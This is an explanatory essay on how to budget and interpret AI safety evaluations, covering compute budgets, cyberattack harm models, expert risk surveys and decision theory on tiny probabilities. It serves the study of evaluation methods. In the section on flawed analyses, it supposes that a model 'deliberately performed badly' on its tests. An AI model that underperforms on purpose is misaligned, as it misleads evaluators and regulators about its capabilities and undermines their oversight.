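Irregular suggests choosing the token budget for each attempt by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker with limited money would spend. A hostile government might pay far more for a single successful attack on a power grid, so evaluators concerned with that threat need to test larger budgets too.

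### When more computing doesn't help

McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, from a typical 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and scores rose by only 0.3 points. All six models had stopped improving within the typical budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. A model answering a medical question gets no such feedback.

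Whether computing helps depends on more than the subject being tested. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that combine evidence from medical research. In one part of the test, the ranking of models depended on how many messages the agents could use, so the developers declined to present that ranking as a property of the models.

In cybersecurity, extra spending also helps more on some tasks than on others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) raised one model's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, and its success rate in hacking challenges rose from 76% to 86%. When the same model investigated attacks on a company's network, raising its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 improved its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Choosing searches carefully mattered more on that task than the amount of computing.

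A short trial at two or three budgets can show which kind of task an evaluator has. If the score doesn't rise with the budget, the money is better spent on more cases or more repeats. On HealthBench, replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised the chance of at least one passing answer from 50% to 78%, even though making attempts longer had achieved almost nothing.

### What a tight budget cuts first

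Hard tasks usually cost the most, so an evaluator who is short of money has a reason to drop them. On one public leaderboard for AI agents, the cost of a single benchmark run varies by a factor of about 10,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. If cost is proportional to task length, dropping the longest of five tasks lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours saves 16/31 of the money, or just over half.

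*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluations under a limited budget. It assumes that the length of task AI systems can manage doubles about every seven months, and that the cost of testing rises in proportion to task length. A full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the current system nearly always completes to those it nearly always fails. If the budget is too small, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. A system reaches the danger threshold when it can do work that would take a person about two weeks.

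Bova compared two ways of deciding whether a system had crossed the threshold. One adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. This method worked when the budget was nearly full. As the budget shrank, it detected the danger late and became more likely to miss it for the whole simulated period, which ran to 2030. Without the hardest tasks, even a very capable system could not earn enough points to reach the threshold.

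The other method fits an S-shaped curve to success against task length and uses it to estimate the time horizon. It detected the danger on time even with a heavily reduced budget. However, the simulation generates its results from the same kind of curve, which favours this method. A real system might improve suddenly on the longest tasks, and a curve fitted to shorter ones would miss that.

The curve also can't correct for tasks that the evaluator ran with too little compute. AISI fitted a similar curve to its cyber results, and its estimate for the most capable models still depended on whether the cap was 2.5 million or 50 million tokens. A task that the agent had too few tokens to finish is recorded as a failure, whereas an omitted task leaves a visible gap in the data. An evaluator without the budget to run the hardest tasks properly may therefore do better to omit them, and say so, than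 to run them with a low token cap.

Running the cheapest tasks first has a similar effect. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed the recorded results of several agent benchmarks to see how early an evaluator could have stopped. On one benchmark, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 11.5% of the money, but it never included enough tasks from every subject area and led to several wrong conclusions about which agent was better. That test covered only four agents, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

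Huang also found no standard fraction of a benchmark's tasks that is safe to rely on. When tasks were chosen in a more balanced way, 15% of one benchmark was enough to compare most pairs of agents reliably, but another needed 90%. On a third, even 95% was not enough when the aim was only to tell which agent scored higher.

### When a weak test is worse than none

A weak test can do harm if people treat a clean result as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the grid model would save only $1.5 million, against $2 million of expected harm. The operator then leaves it off unless a test gives good reason to use it.

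Now suppose the operator buys a $50,000 evaluation that has a 10% chance of finding the fault. After a clean result, the expected harm from switching the model on is still about $1.8 million, which is more than the $1.5 million it would save, so the model should stay off. In that case the operator loses only the $50,000. If managers switch the model on because the result was clean, the operator is about $350,000 worse off on average than without the test, including the test's price.

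The same evaluation would be a bargain for an operator that was going to use the model anyway. A 10% chance of finding the fault is worth $180,000 to that operator, a tenth of the value of a perfect test. A weak test is therefore most dangerous when people are waiting for a reason to go ahead, as they often are before a release.

One protection is to allow a third verdict besides pass and fail. Huang recommends reporting a comparison as unresolved when a partial evaluation can't support a conclusion. On a software benchmark, an evaluator who followed this rule and ran a quarter of the tasks would seldom have been wrong, but would have left 94% of the comparisons unresolved. That may frustrate managers, but forcing an answer would have hidden how little the evaluator knew.

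Evaluators can also publish the test conditions with the score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of computing budgets, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test ended. The grid operator would also need to know how many storms the testers tried and how often they repeated each one. If the testing budget covers thorough tests only for ordinary weather, the operator can use the model on ordinary days and switch it off when the forecast shows a storm.

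## Where do the probabilities come from, and can they be trusted?

The $0.64 million testing budget for the grid model depends on a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model contains a serious fault. Tests that find no failures can't establish that probability when the fault would almost never cause one. Analysts have to calculate it from the probabilities of smaller events or ask experts to estimate it, and they usually do both.

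### Breaking an accident into steps

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident that may never have happened from the chances of the events that would lead to it. The analyst lists the hazards, works out which sequences of events could turn each one into an accident, estimates the probability of each event, and combines the probabilities. The nuclear industry first used the method on a large scale in the 1970s.

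*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains two kinds of diagram that help with this. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. An event tree starts from a first mishap and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard succeeds or fails.

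An event tree for the grid model might contain this path. The figures are invented to match the yearly disaster probability of 1 in 10,000 used earlier.

| Event | Probability, given the events above it | Probability of getting this far in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a dangerous instruction | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The interlock fails to block it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The operator approves it, and the region loses power | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

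The words "given the events above it" matter because the instructions that slip past the interlock may be the ones that also look harmless to a person. If the operator would approve eight in ten of those, the yearly probability is 8 in 10,000. An analyst who measured the operator's alertness on ordinary bad instructions would underestimate that probability by a factor of eight.

### Why assessors of AI use bands

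An engineer can estimate how likely a power station is to fail from the known failure rates of its parts, such as transformers and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The network's behaviour can also change with each update, and it may fail in a way that nobody anticipated. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

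They therefore changed the method. Assessors now review the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the actions its tools and permissions allow, and the parts of society it could affect, and trace paths from these to possible harms, instead of starting from a list of well-known dangers. They also work backwards from the harms. For each path they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each typically spanning a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The results go into a report card.

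Uncertainty of a factor of ten in the probability may not change the best budget much. If the grid model's fault probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the best testing budget is between $0.64 million and $1.8 million, and an operator who spent $1 million would not be far wrong. The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is harder to budget for because it contains the break-even point of about 1 in 3,600. The best budget could then be $0.64 million or nothing, and the operator would need a finer estimate to choose.

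Errors can also compound. One formula suggested by Wisakanto and colleagues multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. If each estimate is ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low.

### From test scores to expected harm

A risk assessment requires an estimate of the harm a model will lead to, but a benchmark score measures only what the model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use expert judgement to estimate harm from benchmark scores. They developed their method on cyberattacks that criminals carry out with a language model's help.

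They begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are plausible or supported by past cases. For each scenario, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first make these estimates for a world without AI, using incident records where they can.

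They then arrange a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at a given step of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and answer again. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm for each draw. The result is a range of possible yearly losses, which can support statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage".

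To check their reviewers, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. It is mildly reassuring that one person could spot planted errors, but this doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

The method is also slow. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built a set of these models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but they held a full expert study for only one scenario, and a single expert reviewed each of the estimates for a world without AI. They also experimented with using language models to simulate experts. In an earlier trial, such simulated experts had agreed closely with one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues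 consider this approach circular, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind as the one being assessed.

### One chain worked through

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wanted a common scale for the danger levels at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. Companies currently describe these levels in different words, which makes them hard to compare. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the proposed scale is expected harm:

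expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, their figures are as follows.

| | Without AI | Added by public access to an advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 60% |
| Loss per success | $4 million | $4 million |
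| Expected harm per year | $100 billion | $12 billion |

The figure of 5,000 extra attempts is based on an assumption that AI increases the existing number by a tenth. The 60% comes from a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88%. That uncertainty alone means the added harm could be anywhere from $5 billion to $18 billion. Success in a simulation may also be a poor guide to success against a real company.

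Anterola and colleagues also calculated this chance of success by multiplying estimates for each phase of the attack, such as getting in, moving through the network and removing data. The result was 8.4%, about a seventh of the first figure, which would reduce the added harm to $1.7 billion. They report the disagreement but don't resolve it.

The main conclusion can hold despite an error of this size. Across ten kinds of attack, they estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Using 8.4% wherever they used 60% lowers the total to about $52 billion. Both totals are far above their $1 billion reference point, which they take from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small frauds. But a regulator deciding whether such a model needs safeguards doesn't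 need to know which total is right.

The probabilities for the rarest and most severe attacks are harder to trust. For disruption of critical infrastructure, Anterola and colleagues assume 1.2 extra attempts a year, a 0.2% chance of success and a $3 billion loss, for an expected loss of about $7 million a year. They chose 0.2% because they doubt that current models help much with attacks this sophisticated. They assume that existing attempts succeed 10% of the time, and at that rate the extra attempts would cost $360 million a year. No test result shows which figure is closer to the truth, which a power company would want to know when deciding how much to spend on evaluation.

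For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues give no total. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how many they kill. Experts can estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against attacks that have never happened. Even for cyberattacks, the minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget.

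### What these models leave out

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the unsolved problems in this kind of modelling. The hardest is validation. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but researchers can't check a model of AI catastrophes this way, because people hope to prevent the events it predicts. Researchers can test some of the model's assumptions separately. For example, an experiment with volunteers can test whether AI doubles a novice's chance of breaking into a network, but not the whole chain of events leading to a catastrophe.

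Most current models also treat their inputs as independent. This is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can make an attack look much less likely than it is. Modellers can include the correlations, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten, and there is little evidence about any of them.

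The models also describe a fixed moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. The models cover only the scenarios somebody chose to include, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound is enough for choosing between two protective measures, but not for showing that a system is safe.

The totals are especially likely to be too low for rare disasters, because the experts' ranges in Murray and colleagues' method describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not how widely individual outcomes vary. An average attack may cost $4 million while one in a thousand costs $2 billion, and experts who think about typical cases can easily leave out the $2 billion attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates fat-tailed risks, and they recommend modelling tail risk separately.

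Adding detail to a model may not help, since each new input may be another guess. Jackson and colleagues prefer to build several simple models with different assumptions and look for conclusions that hold in all of them. For example, the estimated yearly damage from an AI system might be $1 billion in one model and $20 billion in another, but in both, an interlock would prevent more of it than extra staff training.

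### What 272 experts expect

Another approach is to ask many experts directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

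The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy loss to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to rights or democracy on a comparable scale. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

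| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Unsafe competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%. Even with precautions, all 24 stayed above 5%.

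These numbers are remarkably high, and there are good reasons not to take them literally. A mean can hide wide disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 0.5% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the mean is about 5.5%, which none of them believes. The survey format may also have pushed answers up, because people who are unsure tend to put a few points on every level, including the worst. Experts rated only their own specialities, which may be the risks that worry them most, and some volunteered for the survey. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

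Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Different definitions explain part of the gap, since one of the tournaments counted only disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) do.

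The 24 risks also shouldn't be added together, because they overlap heavily. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and several other headings. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 71%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability.

### Is severe failure improbable after all?

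Severe failures can be rare for any one AI system even if the experts are roughly right, because the survey is about all the AI in the world. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. If 1,000 widely used systems contributed equally to that risk, each would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The company testing any one of them would still face all the difficulties of looking for a very rare event.

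A government, by contrast, doesn't need to rely on tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes if it accepts estimates like the experts'. A 5% chance of losing $100 billion is $5 billion of expected harm, and that is for one risk at the very bottom of the catastrophic range. If the experts exaggerate tenfold, the expected harm is still $500 million. A risk of that size is comparable to many that governments already pay to reduce.

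The survey is much less useful for deciding which evaluations to buy. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "practical precautions" vague and didn't ask how well any particular precaution works, so the fall from 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities can't be attributed to testing or any other single precaution.

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic a probability of human extinction from AI.

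One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Car insurers can do this because they have records of millions of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn much from either about whether humans could lose control of a highly intelligent machine.

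Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a tested theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of how AI technology and its regulation will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The higher expert estimates were at least a hundred times the lower superforecaster estimates.

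Differences like this can determine whether any spending is worthwhile. In the corrected version of Jones's economic model, the first dollar spent would buy about $1.23 worth of safety if the experts' 3% estimate applied to the next decade, but only 16 cents' worth if the superforecasters' 0.38% did.

A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's probabilities for very rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, which greatly exaggerates very rare risks. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives a rare event no chance at all can never recover if it happens.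 Cautious forecasters therefore have a reason to overstate rare risks, and hardly anyone would notice if they did.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and that even an expert's guess doesn't provide one. Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models openly.

Hickman replies that probabilities allow people to be held accountable for their judgements. An official who calls a risk "significant" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Murray and colleagues argue similarly for numerical estimates. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase cybercrime losses tenfold and losses stay flat, somebody has to explain why. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in a particular kind of ransomware attack once AI systems master a certain benchmark, and security companies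 should be able to see whether that happens.

This reply works well for ransomware, which happens often enough to count, and badly for extinction. But a decision about testing assumes something about the probability even if nobody states it. A grid operator that pays for any testing is acting as if the chance of a fault is above about 1 in 3,600, and one that pays for none is acting as if it is lower. Stating the probability at least lets other people challenge it.

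Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also narrower than its title might suggest. It concerns extinction, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Blackouts, tired operators and failed interlocks all have reference classes, so an operator can estimate most of the event tree from records and has to guess only the AI model's part. Spending public money on tests also imposes less on citizens than a ban does, and it may produce the evidence needed to justify a ban.

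### Reporting what is not known

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In May 2026, Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed reporting two numbers instead. Belief is the probability that the evidence positively supports. Plausibility is the highest probability that the evidence allows, which equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite.

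If careful measurements have proved that a six-sided die is fair, the belief and the plausibility of rolling a six are both 1/6. If nobody knows anything about the die, it might be loaded to land on six every time or never, so the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 1. Many people would still say 1/6, because they have no reason to favour one side, but the gap between 0 and 1 shows that they have no evidence for that number.

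Most real cases lie between these. Suppose a witness says that a die is fair, and there is a 90% chance that the witness knows. If the witness doesn't know, the die could be fair or biased in any way. The belief in a six is 0.9 × 1/6, or 15%. The belief in some other number is 0.9 × 5/6, or 75%, so the plausibility of a six is 25%. The 10-point gap between the belief in a six and its plausibility is the chance that the witness doesn't know, which would leave no evidence about the die.

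The grid operator could treat its risk analysis as such a witness. If the analysis gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault, and there is a 99% chance that the analysis is sound, the belief is about 0.1% and the plausibility about 1.1%. The best testing budget is about $0.64 million at the lower figure and $1.8 million at the higher one, so a 1% doubt about the analysis affects the budget more than anything in the analysis itself.

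When the gap between the two numbers is wide, the operator still needs a rule for choosing a point within it, or a rule that doesn't use probabilities. Murray and colleagues considered methods of this kind for their own models but chose simpler ones, noting that the calculations can be demanding.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The doubt about the analysis becomes overwhelming when the estimated risk is very small. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of a large particle collider as their main example. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance if its reasoning is correct. The overall chance has two parts:

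P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose an analysis of an AI system puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, such as a wrong assumption or a programming error. The overall risk then also depends on how likely a disaster would be if the analysis is flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
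|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the second row, the true risk is a thousand times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Halving that chance would halve the true risk, but lowering the reported figure to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

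For AI systems, an obvious candidate for the flaw is that a model is more capable than its tests suggest, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately performed badly. Murray and colleagues point out that this error would lower the estimates in all of their risk models at once. They expect its probability would outweigh every other input if they included it.

A weakness of this argument is that the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed is also a guess, and someone could make any activity look dangerous by choosing a high one. A flawed analysis may also have overstated the risk. The sensible starting point for that guess is what people would have believed without the analysis, based on how similar systems have behaved. A chance of 1 in 1,000 might be reasonable for a new model that controls power lines, but it would be absurdly high for a spelling checker.

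A second analysis can greatly reduce the risk of error if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the overall risk in the second row falls to about 2 in a billion. But if a tenth of the first team's errors come from an assumption that the second team shares, the chance that both are wrong is about 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk falls only to about 1 in 10 million. A second team therefore reduces the risk much less if it uses the same benchmarks and simulator than if it starts from different evidence.

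This affects what an evaluation budget should buy. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the reported risk of one in a billion means an expected harm of $1,000, which is barely enough to justify a day of testing. At one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million. More tests of the kind the analysis already relies on could remove almost none of that harm, while a review that halved the chance of a flaw in the analysis would be worth about $500,000.

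## Can a probability be too small to count?

In an expected-harm calculation, a big enough loss makes up for any probability, however small. An operator who applied the formula to every imaginable disaster might therefore spend the whole testing budget on the least likely one. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to defend the conclusion many people draw from this, that very small probabilities shouldn't count at all.

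### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger promises to come back the next day with ten times the money. Pascal puts the chance of that at about 1 in 1,000 and refuses. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal replies that such a large payment is much less likely.

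The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, and Pascal, who always maximises expected happiness, hands over the wallet.

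The mugger wins by getting Pascal to name a probability before hearing the size of the promise. If Pascal's probability fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. But a magician who can create 10 quadrillion happy days might find 1,000 quadrillion no harder, so it isn't clear why the probability should fall a hundredfold. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations. This is sensible, but an estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion may be too low as well as too high.

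A testing budget has the same weakness. The grid operator faces $2 million of expected harm from a serious fault in its AI model. If a consultant describes a one in a quadrillion chance of losing $10²⁴, the expected harm from that scenario is $1 billion, 500 times as much. If the operator replies that the chance is a thousand times lower, the consultant can get back to $1 billion by making the loss a thousand times larger.

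In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint by appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. The stranger's argument doesn't rely on magic, and some arguments for preventing human extinction have a similar form, so the story matters to people who set safety budgets.

### What fanaticism means

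Fanaticism is the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure thing if the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, gives a precise version. Take any probability ε above zero and any finite value v. Fanaticism holds that there is some finite value V for which

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain

The definition doesn't specify how large V must be, and the stakes need not be infinite. Expected value theory, which ranks options by their average value, implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit.

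For safety evaluation, the relevant claim is the corresponding one about losses. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) calls it negative fanaticism, the view that for any sacrifice and any probability above zero, some disaster is bad enough that people should make the sacrifice to avoid that probability of it. Many people find this easier to accept than the claim about gains. They would never swap a good life for a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of a better one, but they might hesitate to dismiss a small risk of destroying everything.

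### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent trade, so the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years, again multiplying the probability by 0.999, and keeps making offers of this kind.

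| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, but a person who takes every trade will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three unwelcome features.

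- **Recklessness** accepts the whole chain. It is their name for what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
- **Timidity** refuses a trade somewhere along the chain. At that point, no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Intransitivity** accepts every single trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. Somebody can then prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

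The chain also works for losses, starting from a certain loss of $100,000. A loss ten times larger but 0.1% less likely seems worse, and repeating that change seems to make things worse each time. After 50,000 steps, the operator faces a negligible chance of an unimaginable loss. If every step really made things worse, the operator would be better off paying $100,000 to avoid that chance.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example that makes timidity uncomfortable. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Engineers can alter the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. They can alter it again to save 100,000, or 998 when it malfunctions. After 1,000 alterations it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives or, when it malfunctions, none. A timid person can hold that the original machine was at least as good as the final one, but only by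 rejecting one of the alterations, even though each multiplies the usual number of lives saved by ten and reduces the number saved in the rare malfunction by one.

People usually justify timidity by saying that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point additional good years hardly matter. This view leads to extreme caution near the limit. Suppose a coin flip brings 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the limit, this view implies that it would be wrong to accept one more second of misery on tails in return for 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, even though the chance of heads is one half.

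Recklessness has its own difficulty, which the St Petersburg game illustrates. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and gets 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. A reckless person would therefore rather play than receive any prize the game offers. After winning any prize, they would give it up, along with some additional value, to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view allows gambles like this, including views that don't use expected value.

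### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad choice. The main argument against it is that it seems absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a 1% risk as zero, their intuitions about a probability of one in a quadrillion are probably unreliable too.

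Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either exceptions to a principle about scale or a sudden jump in how they value gambles. Under the principle, if saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain should be better than a 90% chance of saving 2,000. The jump would fall between two almost identical probabilities, and even the largest prize at the lower probability would be no better than the smallest prize at the higher one.

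The argument Wilkinson emphasizes most adapts an old one from population ethics. Whether it is good to have a child now surely doesn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so a theory that implies it does must be wrong. Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism leads to a similar dependence.

Suppose a donor who cares about the total amount of good in the world can either save one life for certain or take a one in a million chance of saving an enormous number. The donor doesn't know how well life went in ancient Egypt, and that uncertainty amounts to many millions of lives' worth of value. Now consider any target for the world's total value.

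- The sure option makes the difference only if the world would otherwise miss the target by less than one life. With so much uncertainty, such a near miss is extremely unlikely.
- The long shot makes the difference whenever it pays off and the world would otherwise have missed the target.

If the uncertainty is wide enough and has fat enough tails, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure option to reach any given target, and more likely to reach some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and nearly all agree that it makes an option better. An opponent of fanaticism must then say that the long shot is better for a donor who is unsure about ancient Egypt, but may be no better for one who knows its history. The donor would have to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, even though neither charity can change what happened there.

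Wilkinson adds a stranger case, in which a donor could spend years researching the ancient Indus Valley. The donor might know in advance that the sure option would prove at least as good as the long shot, whatever the research revealed. Even so, the donor would have to choose the long shot until the research was complete.

But distant facts may sometimes be relevant. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney imagines that humanity can escape a doomed Earth in one of two spacecraft. The first will work only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the second only if it is otherwise empty. The two possibilities are equally likely. Tarsney thinks people could reasonably choose the second, to avoid the risk of a universe with no intelligent life left in it. They would be letting facts about remote civilisations guide a choice that can't affect those civilisations. Anyone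 who finds this reasonable has less reason to be shocked by Wilkinson's result.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct reply to the mugger is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions, an approach called small-probability discounting. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton revived it in 2014 and 2019, respectively.

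Smith's argument begins with the fact that nobody can calculate with perfect precision. Everyone agrees that people may ignore an outcome with a probability of exactly zero. If a rule for real people has to allow some margin of error, they may also ignore an outcome whose probability is within that margin. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin of error, so people could ignore probabilities up to twice the original margin, then three times, and eventually all of them. Smith claims only that people may ignore tiny probabilities, not that they must, and allows the threshold to vary from one decision to another.

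Monton argues that because we only live once, we can't rely on gains and losses averaging out over many decisions, which is a common defence of expected value. Nobody lives long enough for a one in a quadrillion gamble to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force for a person's private choices. It has less for moral choices, because many people make them and the results can average out across all of them. Results can similarly average out across the thousands of plants a regulator is responsible for.

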